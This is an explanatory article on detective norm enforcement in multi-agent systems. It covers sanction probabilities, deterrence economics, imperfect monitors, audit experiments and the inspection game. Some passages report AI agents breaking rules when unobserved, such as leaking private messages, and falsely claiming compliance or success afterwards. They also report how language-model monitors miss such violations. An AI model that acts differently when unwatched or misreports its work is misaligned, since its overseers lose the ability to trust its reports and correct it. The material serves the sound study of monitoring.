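# How detective enforcement fails in multi-agent systems: undetected violations, lazy or corrupt enforcers, and blocked sanctions

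## What is detective control, and where can it fail?

Detective control enforces a rule by watching for violations and punishing the violators who are caught, while leaving agents able to break the rule. Tax audits, speed cameras and ticket inspections all work this way. The alternative is preventive control, where the designer of a system makes violations impossible. Computer scientists study the choice between the two in normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of self-directed agents (programs, robots or people) under shared rules. Legal thinkers have studied punishment since at least the 1760s, when Cesare Beccaria wrote about it.

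A norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and agents can break it. A normative system consists of the norms in force and the roles of those who make, judge and enforce them. A sanction is a penalty that an agent incurs for violating a norm. An enforcer is an agent whose role is to detect, report, judge or punish violations. Enforcers that only observe and report, whether human or software, are called monitors.

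The field's definition of a normative multi-agent system allows for disobedience. Participants at a first workshop in 2005 described it as a system whose agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", according to Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. A second workshop in 2007 added mechanisms for detecting violations and enforcing norms to the definition. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009), in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, accordingly class norms as a kind of soft constraint, which a system can fail to satisfy and still carry on.

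### The gate and the train

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, computer scientists at Turin and Luxembourg, explain the two kinds of control with public transport. In a metro station with a gate, nobody reaches the platform without a ticket. Anyone can board a train, but an inspector may come through and fine any passenger found without a ticket. The norm is the same in both places, but compliance on the train depends a good deal on what the passenger expects the inspector to do.

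Grossi and colleagues model what can happen in a system as a tree of choices, in which norms mark some of the resulting states as violations. A norm has the form *pre* → [*a*]*viol*, meaning that doing *a* when the conditions *pre* hold leads to a violation. Preventive control, which this literature also calls regimentation, removes that branch from the tree. Detective control keeps the branch but changes the payoff at the end of it. Their example is a robot arm that stacks blocks. The arm gains 1 by shifting a block that still has others on top of it, which the designer forbids, and 0 by making a legal move. If the designer removes the branch, only the legal move remains. If the designer swaps the two payoffs, the arm can still make the forbidden move, but it gains 0 by doing so and 1 by making the legal move.

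In some intermediate arrangements, the agent acts first, someone checks the result later, and the system undoes the action if the result is bad. For example, a database can accept an update, then roll it back if it finds that another update arrived at the same moment. Grossi and colleagues also describe a tax regime in which the authorities wait three years before checking whether a person who left the country has really gone, and cancel the consequences of leaving if the person has come back. This approach is more flexible than a gate, but it suits only reversible actions. The tax regime also shares part of the train's weakness, because an official still has to do the checking.

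### Why leave a norm breakable?

Even where a gate can be built, a breakable norm has the advantage of letting agents deal with cases nobody foresaw. Grossi and colleagues agree that a gate is the simpler idea, and they observe that policy makers often favour it because agents make mistakes. But policy makers make mistakes too, and they write norms before they know every case the norms will cover. For example, a passenger who jumps aboard without a ticket to help someone having a seizure breaks the norm, and probably should, but a gate would keep that passenger out.

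In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz also note that when agents interact unpredictably, designers struggle to write norms that will serve the system's goals in every operating context. They therefore propose keeping the norms and revising the sanctions while the system runs. They also value sanctions as a way to control agents without limiting their autonomy. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) give the same reason for using sanctions, and add that central coordination becomes impractical once a system is large and widely distributed.

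Some violations also cannot be prevented, or can be prevented only by unacceptable means. A library cannot make it impossible to keep a book past two weeks. An employer can take away an employee's access to a file, but cannot stop her from repeating what she read in it without a degree of control over people that Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, think we are right to refuse. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that in physical systems, a designer can block a forbidden command but cannot guarantee that the forbidden state never occurs. A building controller can reject every order to heat a room past 26 degrees, but a heatwave can still make the room hotter than that.

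Breakable norms are not the right choice everywhere. Baum and colleagues say that for some prohibitions, such as those on fraud and breaching a confidence, nothing the violator stands to gain should count as a reason to go ahead. They want these violations blocked in advance wherever possible, through access controls or by requiring two people to approve an action. Grossi and colleagues report that most people prefer enforcement to regimentation, but they add the condition "at least, when the legal system is reliable."

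### What can go wrong

Boella and van der Torre list several ways in which detective control may be unreliable. Enforcers may detect violations too rarely, be lazy, or take bribes. An agent may have conflicting obligations, so that it violates one norm by keeping another. Agents may block prosecution or sanctions, and some may be able to change the rules.

Boella and van der Torre give one reason for all these failures, which is that detective control consists of actions by agents. Agents can make errors, and other agents can influence what they do. A train inspector, for example, can overlook a passenger, skip a carriage or take a bribe.

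When Grossi and colleagues first swap the robot arm's payoffs, they assume that punishment is infallible. They then drop that assumption and add an enforcer, who moves after the arm and chooses whether to punish or reward it. If the enforcer rewards a violation, the arm keeps its gain of 1, as if there were no norm. So the enforcer also needs a norm, one requiring it to punish violators and leave the others alone. Norms for enforcers or rule-makers are called procedural norms. In the version of the game where everyone complies, the enforcer earns 1 for doing its job and 0 for neglecting it. Without that difference, the enforcer has no reason within the game to do its job.

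### Selfish agents, respectful agents and the violation game

The damage a weak enforcer does depends on which agents are subject to the norm. A selfish agent obeys only when the consequences make obedience worthwhile, while a respectful agent obeys because it is a norm, whether or not violations are sanctioned. A respectful passenger would still buy a ticket if the train had no inspectors.

For the selfish passenger, boarding becomes what Boella and van der Torre (2005) call a violation game. In *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, they have the agent treat the normative system as another player with goals and desires, whose wishes are the agent's obligations. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the system will count the action as a violation and, if so, whether it will impose the sanction. The agent then picks the action that leaves it best off given these predictions.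 This lets the model cover many ways of violating a norm in the belief that no sanction will follow, and each failure on the list can give an agent grounds for such a belief.

Only a fairly capable agent can make this sort of calculation. An earlier classification, in *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and Van der Torre, 2004), sorts the reasons for obeying or disobeying by how complex an agent must be to have them. The simplest agent has only motivations, so a passenger might ride free just because the fare is high. A passenger who also has abilities might be unable to pay because the ticket machine is out of order. One who also has beliefs might not pay because they think inspectors never work on Sundays. The most complex agents can also act to find things out, such as by looking down the carriage for an inspector before sitting down.

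Researchers who build AI agents from scratch can make them selfish or respectful. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this approach does not carry over to large language models, because the field's definition assumes a designed cognitive mechanism, and researchers may not know what mechanisms are at work in a language model.

Baum and colleagues think that current training at least leans towards the selfish kind. They compare this kind to a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it, treating the fine as simply a price. They argue that reward-based training can teach a norm only in this way, as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. Take an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose private messages. One version of the agent always obeys, while another leaks a message whenever a leak would help and nobody would notice.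 In training episodes where a reviewer would notice the leak, the two behave identically and earn the same reward. In scored episodes where the reviewer would miss the leak, the second version closes a deal that would otherwise stall, and earns more. Unscored episodes don't affect training. The reward therefore sometimes favours the version that leaks, and never the honest one.

The argument is about what training selects for, and Baum and colleagues do not claim that any particular model has turned out selfish. It also assumes that some tasks succeed only through an unnoticed violation, and they accept that easing the pressure to finish tasks would make violations rarer. The part about penalties does not apply to training on demonstrations, which attaches no penalty to violations. Still, the argument gives designers a good reason not to assume respect in an AI agent, so they have to ask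 whether the sanction is enough.

### From the act to the punishment

For a sanction to reach a violator, someone must observe the act, the observer must report it honestly, the case must go to prosecution without anyone blocking it, and someone must then carry out the sanction. If any of these steps fails, the violator keeps its gain.

Criminologists break up punishment by the courts in much the same way. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, treat the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that a charge follows the capture, a conviction the charge, and a sanction the conviction. In their model an offender goes ahead when the gain, minus the expected sanction, minus other costs such as shame or a victim's resistance, exceeds some threshold. Set the other costs and the threshold to zero, and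 write out the four steps, and a selfish agent complies when

*G* < *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *S*

where *G* is the gain from the violation, *S* is the size of the sanction, and the four probabilities belong to observation, honest report, prosecution and execution. The right-hand side is the expected sanction. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so *p*₃ is the share of honestly reported violations that reach prosecution, which may be very different from the share of all violations that do.

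As an illustration, suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the violation is worth 20 to the agent. The third column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each row, and the fourth shows the sanction a designer would think sufficient if they counted only those steps.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Sanction must exceed | Failures at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
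| Somebody observes the act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | Too little monitoring; lazy enforcers |
| The observer reports it honestly | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50 | Bribery |
| The case goes to prosecution | 0.7 | 0.28 | about 71 | Agents who block the prosecution |
| Somebody carries out the sanction | 0.9 | 0.252 | about 79 | Agents who block the sanction |

If a designer accounts only for detection and sets the sanction just above 40, the expected sanction would be about 10, half of what the violator gains, and a selfish agent would break the norm every time. No single step after detection looks alarming, but together they let about half of the detected violators go, which reduces deterrence as much as missing half of all violations. Even perfect monitoring would raise the probability that a violation is sanctioned only to 0.504, so the designer would still need a sanction of about 40.

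Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected sanction. If an enforcer goes from reporting honestly in eight cases out of ten to four, the expected sanction falls by the same proportion as if the chance of observation had dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling the number of bribes an enforcer takes has little effect when bribes are rare, since going from one case in a hundred to two lowers the chance of an honest report only from 0.99 to 0.98. In theory, a larger sanction can make up for a low probability at any step, unless that probability is zero, although trading severity for probability has its own limits. If every inspector takes the bribe, the size of the fine matters to the passenger only because it may affect the size of the bribe.

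The probabilities that matter are also specific to the particular violation. Nagin and colleagues stress that the risk of capture varies from house to house on a single street, and that burglars notice an open door, a missing alarm or an alley at the back. The violator's identity can matter as much. An agent with a friend among the prosecutors might face a probability of 0.35 at the third step, where others face 0.7. The product of its probabilities is then 0.126, and deterring it would take a sanction of about 159, while 80 is enough for everyone else. An average over all agents would hide this difference.

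Nagin's *Deterrence* gives a reason not to treat the steps as interchangeable, even though the formula does. Getting caught is harmful in itself, because friends and family disapprove and an arrest can damage a person's social and economic standing whatever the court later decides. Suppose exposure carries a cost of 10 as soon as an honest report comes in, which happens with probability 0.4. This adds 4 to the expected cost and lowers the necessary sanction from about 79 to about 63. The early steps now matter more than the late ones. A software agent may have no standing to lose, unless its designers have given it a reputation that other agents consult. Nagin and colleagues also report that the evidence for certainty as a deterrent concerns almost exclusively the chance of getting caught, so the later factors in the product are supported more by arithmetic than by measurement.

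An enforcer may also frame an innocent agent by reporting it as a violator, or an ordinary agent may make a false report against another. The formula leaves this out because it assumes no penalty for agents that comply. When innocent agents are sanctioned too, complying protects an agent less, so deterrence weakens. The simplest scheme in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has this risk. AI agents can report one another, and the system removes every agent that anyone reports. Every report leads to prosecution and sanction, so the scheme depends entirely on honest reports.

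### Before anyone observes anything

The table leaves out conflicting obligations and changes to the rules because they act before the four steps, by affecting what counts as a violation. An agent under two norms that it cannot keep together will violate one of them however well the four steps work. Larger sanctions on both norms do not change this. Respect for norms does not prevent the violation either, because it gives the agent a reason to follow both.

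In the model of Grossi and colleagues, the enforcer's duties refer to the label "violation", so a rule change that alters which acts carry the label also changes what the enforcer must punish. They show a designer extending the label to a move that used to be legal, which gives the existing enforcer a duty to punish it. An agent with the power to change the rules can do the reverse and remove the label from its own act. Its expected sanction would then be zero even if all four probabilities were 1.

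## How often must violations be detected?

The best-known answer, from economics, is that violations hardly ever need to be detected if the sanction is large enough. Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gave the argument its modern form. The argument depends on conditions that many systems fail to meet. It also assumes that the designer can choose the rate of detection, but the designer often has little choice when the monitor has few cameras and a small budget.

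### A rare large fine or a frequent small one

Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. The authorities can influence that choice through *p*, the probability that an offence ends in a conviction, and *f*, the punishment. Becker adds up society's losses from crime as

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

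where *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net harm they do, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of the punishments. The factor *b* is about zero for fines, because somebody else receives the money. It is above one for prison, which costs the taxpayer as well as the prisoner.

If offenders are risk neutral, a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 matters as much to them as a certain loss of 100, so they respond only to the product *pf*. If the authorities then halve *p* and double *f*, the number of offences, the harm and the total cost of punishment all stay the same. Only *C* changes, falling because the police and courts have less to do. The authorities can repeat this step indefinitely, so the cheapest policy is to convict very few offenders and give them enormous punishments. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*,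 illustrate this with an act that does $1,000 of harm. A $4,000 fine imposed on one violator in four costs violators $1,000 on average, as does a $10,000 fine imposed on one in ten, but the larger fine needs much less enforcement.

Becker did not believe that real offenders were risk neutral. People with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker shows that this would be true if offenders liked risk, since a rare large fine is more of a gamble than a frequent small one with the same average. Early studies of seven felonies in the United States also suggested that certainty deters more. For offenders like these, the best *p* is well above zero. Risk-averse offenders dislike the gamble, so the rare large fine deters them more. But Polinsky and Shavell add that very high fines then impose a heavy risk on those who still violate,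 which is a reason to set fines below the maximum. A software agent built to maximise its average payoff is risk neutral, so Becker's simplest case may fit some multi-agent systems better than it fits human offenders.

### Where the trade-off breaks down

An agent cannot pay more than it has. If its wealth is *W* and the detection rate is *p*, the expected sanction is at most *p* × *W*, so deterring a violation worth *G* requires a detection rate above *G*/*W*. For a violation worth 20 and an agent with a deposit of 100, that means catching more than one violation in five, however large the fine. If an agent can leave and return under a new name with nothing at stake, no detection rate is high enough. Polinsky and Shavell suggest fining the principal, such as an employer, for whatever the agent cannot pay. For a software agent, the natural principal is the person or firm that deploys it.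 They also note that a sanction on a dangerous act can be smaller than a sanction on the harm it sometimes causes. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage, its owner may be able to pay a $1 million fine for using the tank but not a $10 million fine for the spill.

Very large sanctions for minor violations also leave no heavier sanction to deter major ones. Beccaria made this point in the eighteenth century, and *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) restates it with the example of a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal 5,000. Suppose every violation in a data system carries the maximum sanction of 100, and the monitor catches one violator in four. An agent that gains 30 by copying a single record expects to lose 25, so it goes ahead. Copying the rest of the database then adds nothing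 to the expected sanction. A graduated scale restores the incentive to stop at one record, but it requires low sanctions for minor violations, and some agents will gain more from those violations than they expect to lose.

The designer could instead watch more closely for the worst violations, as when police put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims. This works only if enforcers can look for each kind of violation separately. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an officer at the roadside may notice litterers, speeders and drivers who run red lights, so the chance of detection is the same for all of them. That chance has to be high enough to deter the most harmful act, for which the fine is already at its maximum.

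Mistakes weaken deterrence in both directions. Suppose enforcers examine an agent with probability *p*, clear a guilty agent with probability ε₁, and find an innocent one guilty with probability ε₂. Violating the norm then costs *p*(1 − ε₁)*f* on average and complying costs *p*ε₂*f*, so a risk-neutral agent violates when

*G* > (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × *p* × *f*

Failing to punish a violator and punishing an innocent agent weaken deterrence equally. If each error rate is 10%, a fine that averages $1,000 deters only as much as an $800 fine would without errors. If the two rates add up to 1, as they would if the enforcer tossed a coin, no fine deters anybody. If they add up to less than 1, a larger fine can make up for the errors, but wrongly punished agents then pay the larger fine too, and innocent agents often far outnumber violators. Stigler adds that wrongful convictions use up resources and reduce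 public confidence in the enforcement system.

Severe punishments can also lower the probability of conviction. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh. Raising *f* then reduces *p*, so policymakers can no longer freely trade one for the other.

Deterrence depends on how likely an agent believes a sanction is. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an authority raises the chance of a sanction from 10% to 15%, but people take a year to notice, so the extra spending deters hardly anyone in that year. Rare sanctions are especially hard to learn about. A $100,000 fine imposed on one violation in a hundred and a $4,000 fine imposed on one in four both average $1,000 per violation. But an agent that commits ten violations has about a 90% chance of escaping every time under the rare fine, and about a 6% chance under the frequent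 one. If it escapes every time and judges the risk from its own experience, it will probably conclude that nobody is checking. An agent can also overestimate the risk and obey norms that nobody enforces, which helps the designer only until the agent finds out.

### Why software monitors miss violations

So there is usually a minimum detection rate, which depends on what agents can pay, the worst violation and what agents believe. A monitor may not be able to reach that rate. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, trace the need for monitoring to agents' autonomy. If a designer cannot prevent every violation, someone has to watch for them.

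Most early proposals for software monitors assumed that the monitor sees every action. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, explain why this is unrealistic. Observation costs money. Speed radars, for example, are expensive to install and maintain, so traffic authorities put a few at critical places. Some acts also happen outside the institution that the monitor serves. The authorities may never witness a black-market sale, though they can detect the money laundering that follows.

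A monitor may also see an action but be unable to tell whether it meets the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work, but it cannot easily judge whether the text is proper feedback.

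A designer can respond by adding monitors or by using the existing ones better. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a monitor that selects which of its resources to deploy, since resources are limited and observation uses them. Criado and Such leave the norms and cameras unchanged and have the monitor infer what happened where it could not observe.

### Inferring the actions nobody saw

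In their example, three robots serve six offices, *a* to *f*, and a norm forbids any robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*. The monitor knows that robot 1 starts in *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*.

In the first round, robot 1 moves from *a* to *b* in front of a camera. Robots 2 and 3 both move into *a* through corridors without cameras. Both break the norm, because robot 1 was in *a* when the round began. A monitor that relies on what it saw finds no violation in this round.

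In the next round, a camera picks up robot 3 on its way out of *a*. The monitor can now reason backwards:

1. Robot 3 must have been in *a* at the end of the first round, or it could not have left from there.
2. From *e*, robot 3 could have gone to *a*, *d* or *f*. Only *a* fits, so it moved from *e* to *a*, which was occupied. The monitor has identified a violation and knows the exact move.
3. From *d*, robot 2 could have gone to *a* or *e*. The monitor cannot tell which, but both offices were occupied when the round began, so robot 2 broke the norm either way. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation.

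The monitor can run this reasoning in two ways. Full reconstruction lists every combination of moves by all the unseen robots, discards those that contradict the known facts, and accepts a move only if it appears in every remaining combination. This is impractical in large systems because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Approximate reconstruction lists each robot's possible moves separately and accepts a move when it is the only one left for that robot. It also reports a violation when every move open to a robot was forbidden, which is how it catches robot 2.

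The monitor reports a violation only when no innocent explanation fits, but its certainty depends on its model of the world. In the example, every robot must move in every round, and if robot 2 could have stayed in *d*, the monitor could not report it. Criado and Such also assume that actions have predictable effects and that only the agents change the state. Obligations are harder to monitor than prohibitions, because one observed action can prove that an agent did something forbidden, but proving that it didn't do something required means accounting for everything it did.

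Criado and Such tested the method by simulating buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. They varied the share of corridors with cameras. The table gives the percentage of violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observation only | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
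| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 60% of corridors, inference raises detection from 55% to 81%. If detection were the only weak step, inference would reduce the sanction needed to deter a violation worth 20 from about 36 to about 25.

In buildings small enough for full reconstruction, with at most ten offices and five robots, cameras in 40% of corridors caught 32% of violations by observation alone. Full reconstruction caught 68%, and the approximate method did about as well. In another set of simulations, with randomly generated actions and several norms at once, full reconstruction did better than the approximate method by 18% on average.

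The benefit shrinks as agents have more options. In the large buildings with the fewest corridors, the approximate method identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% by observation. With every possible corridor in place, it identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% by observation. The robots also chose their moves at random, so the simulations do not test the method against selfish agents that know where the cameras are. Such agents would choose violations that left an innocent explanation open.

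### Enforcing a norm that the monitor can check

Alechina and colleagues change the norm instead of the monitor. They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on a situation. If two situations have the same results on every test, the monitor cannot tell them apart, so it cannot enforce a norm that treats them differently.

Their example is a road with a limit of 60 mph, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can identify a car at 80 as speeding but cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70. The designer has to choose between two norms that the camera can check. The looser norm forbids only driving at 80, while the stricter one treats every car that might be speeding as a violator, which with this camera means every car.

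Suppose 100 cars pass, 70 at 60 mph, 20 at 70 and 10 at 80. Under the looser norm, the authority fines 10 of the 30 speeders and no lawful drivers. Under the stricter norm, it fines all 30 speeders and all 70 lawful drivers, so in the formula for mistakes ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 1. The stricter norm leaves no violations undetected, but it has no deterrent effect because a driver pays the same fine at every speed. The looser norm does deter driving at 80, but once selfish drivers learn what the camera can detect, they can all drive at 70, which in effect raises the limit by 10 mph.

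Alechina and colleagues choose the looser norm, because the authority then never punishes a driver who kept to the original limit. Each of their norms has a condition that activates it, a required or forbidden state, and a deadline. To loosen a prohibition, their procedure narrows the condition and the forbidden state to cases the monitor can be sure of, and ends the prohibition as soon as the deadline might have arrived. To loosen an obligation, it narrows the condition in the same way, accepts anything that might count as fulfilment, and waits until the deadline has certainly passed. They prove that any other norm that the monitor can check, and that never punishes a compliant agent, misses at least as many violations. Computing the looser norm can take time exponential in the size of the original norms, and they show that the problem is hard enough that no method is likely to avoid this.

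On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras would enforce the true limit in a few places, while many cheap ones would enforce an adjusted limit over more of the road. The better choice depends on how much harm the undetected speeders do.

### What happened when inspectors checked more often

Two large field experiments raised the inspection rate and measured how people responded. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. Every project already had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. In randomly selected subdistricts, which contained 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The other 325 villages stayed at 4%.

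To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about wages. Missing expenditure was the gap between what a village reported spending and what the road should have cost. Some material is always lost in construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure this loss.

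In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. The size of the drop varied with the statistical method, and one estimate for roads alone was only 4.8 percentage points, too small to rule out chance. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, every method gave a drop of about nine points. Losses fell because villages used more materials and labour, since officials had hardly inflated prices to begin with. Villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the losses, rather than the auditors' corrections.

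Even so, a twenty-five-fold increase in the audit rate removed less than a third of the theft. Olken found that the auditors were not completely corrupt, because their scores tended to agree with the independent engineers' scores. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as badly kept ledgers or tenders without paperwork, which did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more to fear from the public meeting where auditors read out their findings. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years. The audits made inspection more likely, but the later steps from observation to sanction stayed weak.

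Some officials also seem to have switched to a form of gain that the auditors did not check, since project jobs for their relatives became more common in the audited villages. Asking ordinary villagers to monitor the projects achieved less. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings on project spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the overall amount missing hardly changed.

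*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in India that doubled the rate of environmental inspections at a random group of industrial plants. The plants complied only slightly more than before. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist from the state regulator made the visits, and the regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra ones.

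In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect plants in the group, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find the extreme polluters. These plants matter most for enforcement because Duflo and colleagues estimate that the costs of regulation fall largely on them, while a moderately dirty plant had much less to lose from an inspection.

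Duflo and colleagues found that, before the experiment, the regulator was already sending inspectors where it expected the worst pollution. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Suppose a programme adds two visits a year at every plant. A plant that used to receive one visit every two years now receives five times as many, but a plant that already received ten gets only a fifth more. The average inspection rate rises a lot, but the rate at the worst violators barely changes. In simulations with a model fitted to the data, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

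This probably explains much of the contrast with Indonesia, where officials had previously had little chance of being audited. Those selected for the extra audits knew that they would be audited, and the findings would embarrass them in front of their neighbours. In India, the extra visits went mostly to plants with little to fear from them. Duflo and colleagues also conclude that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so the result does not count against inspection in general.

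### Language models as monitors

AI agents that work through text and code can leave a record of everything they do, so monitoring them may cost much less than inspecting a factory. The hard part is then judging what the record shows, which developers can delegate to another language model. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, for instance, uses a language model's verdict as the "ground truth" about whether an agent broke a norm.

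Enforcement would be cheaper still if violators reported themselves, and Polinsky and Shavell show how to encourage this. If a violator faces a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100, so an offer to settle for $95 makes confessing worthwhile while barely weakening deterrence.

AI agents do not reliably confess, at least without such an offer. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking in realistic work environments, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied after 12 of 20 sampled violations, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so after 12 of 19. Two other models never falsely claimed compliance, but their samples were only 10 and 5 runs. The six models that broke rules most often each disclosed the violation in at most 9 of their 19 or 20 runs. A monitor that reads only an agent's final report would therefore miss many violations, especially by the agents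 that commit the most.

Reading more than the agent's report does not guarantee a good judgement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success after failing at a task. Such a claim does not necessarily break a norm, but detecting it also requires comparing what the agent says with what it did. These false claims accounted for 45% of failures in simulated airline work and 48% in simulated retail work. For coding agents that operated simulated apps, a language model judge scored 0.537 at detecting false claims, while a lightweight detector scored 0.953.

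*Empty Commitments* (2026) gives fuller error rates for a related problem, agents that promise users something they cannot deliver. It compares an automated checker with 400 human labels. The checker caught 92% of the failures that humans had marked, and 69% of the cases it flagged were real failures. Its typical mistake was to treat a deferral or a clarifying question as an empty promise.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound replies that the checker flags. It would be about 41% if half of the labelled replies were failures. Under the formula for mistakes, error rates of 8% and 41% leave 0.51 of the expected sanction. A designer who punished agents based on this checker's flags would therefore need to double the fine to get the same deterrence, and two in five of the innocent agents it checked would pay that fine.

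The ratio of false flags to correct ones gets worse when violations are rare. Among 10,000 replies with 100 failures, a checker with the same error rates would flag 92 of the failures and about 4,100 sound replies. A person could clear the innocent agents by reviewing the flagged replies, but would have to read about 4,200 to confirm 92 violations.

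## Why do enforcers stop checking?

Checking takes time and effort, and it finds nothing when everyone complies. An inspector who checks a whole train and finds that every passenger has a valid ticket has gained nothing, and so has a reason to skip the next train. Once passengers notice, some of them stop buying tickets, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The detection rate therefore depends on what enforcers gain and lose by checking, as well as on how many enforcers there are.

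### The inspection game

Game theorists model this as an inspection game. An agent decides whether to violate a norm, and at the same time an inspector decides whether to check. A violator gains *g* but also pays a fine *f* if the inspector checks. Checking costs the inspector *c*, and catching a violator brings the inspector a benefit *b*, such as a bonus. Both players are selfish, the fine exceeds the gain, and the benefit of a catch exceeds the cost of a check. With *g* = 10, *f* = 50, *c* = 4 and *b* = 20, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first.

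| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −40, 16 | 10, 0 |
| Agent complies | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the inspector always checks, the agent complies. The inspector can then save 4 by not checking, which makes violation pay, which makes checking pay again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is one where both choose at random:

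1. The agent gains *g* for certain and pays *f* only if the inspector checks. It is indifferent when the probability of a check is *g*/*f*, which is 10/50, or 0.2. If checks were more frequent, no agent would violate, and if they were less frequent, every agent would.
2. The inspector pays *c* for certain and receives *b* only if the agent has violated the norm. It is indifferent when the probability of a violation is *c*/*b*, which is 4/20, or also 0.2.

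Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. A larger fine therefore changes how often inspectors check, and a larger benefit for inspectors changes how often agents violate. The table shows the average results for 100 encounters.

| | Checks | Violations | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 50, *b* = 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Fine doubled to 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Benefit doubled to 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

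If the benefit is a bonus, doubling it costs the authority nothing extra in equilibrium, because the authority pays half as many bonuses. Four bonuses of 20 and two bonuses of 40 both total 80, which is also what the inspectors spend on 20 checks. A very large bonus would make violations very rare but would also tempt an inspector to frame innocent agents.

In the game, blocking prosecutions also increases violations, because it makes catching anyone less rewarding for the inspector. Suppose somebody blocks prosecution after half of all catches, and the inspector earns the bonus only when a sanction follows. The agent then loses an average of 25 per catch, and the inspector gains an average of 10. Checks rise to 40 per 100 encounters, which brings the expected sanction back up to 10, but violations also rise to 40 per 100.

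### Does a larger fine deter anybody?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this game to attack the economic theory of deterrence, including Becker's version. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because rain does not depend on who is outdoors. But a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught that way, because police respond to how drivers behave. Treating an opponent like the weather is a mistake Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

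Rewarding compliance also fails to reduce violations. If the authority pays 5 to every agent that complies, a violation is worth only 5 more than compliance, so inspectors can halve their checks to 10 per 100 encounters, and violations stay at 20. Tsebelis concludes that welfare programmes would not reduce crime in equilibrium either, and extends the argument to regulated firms, countries under economic sanctions and subordinates in organisations. An authority that wants fewer violations should change its monitors' payoffs.

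Tsebelis and Becker agree that a large fine leads to less enforcement. In Becker's account the authority chooses to check less, whereas in the inspection game the inspectors cut back on their own. They disagree about whether an authority can reduce violations by raising the fine. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review in which Nagin found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Tsebelis calls this evidence indirect, and it is weak support because an effect that researchers have failed to measure may still exist.

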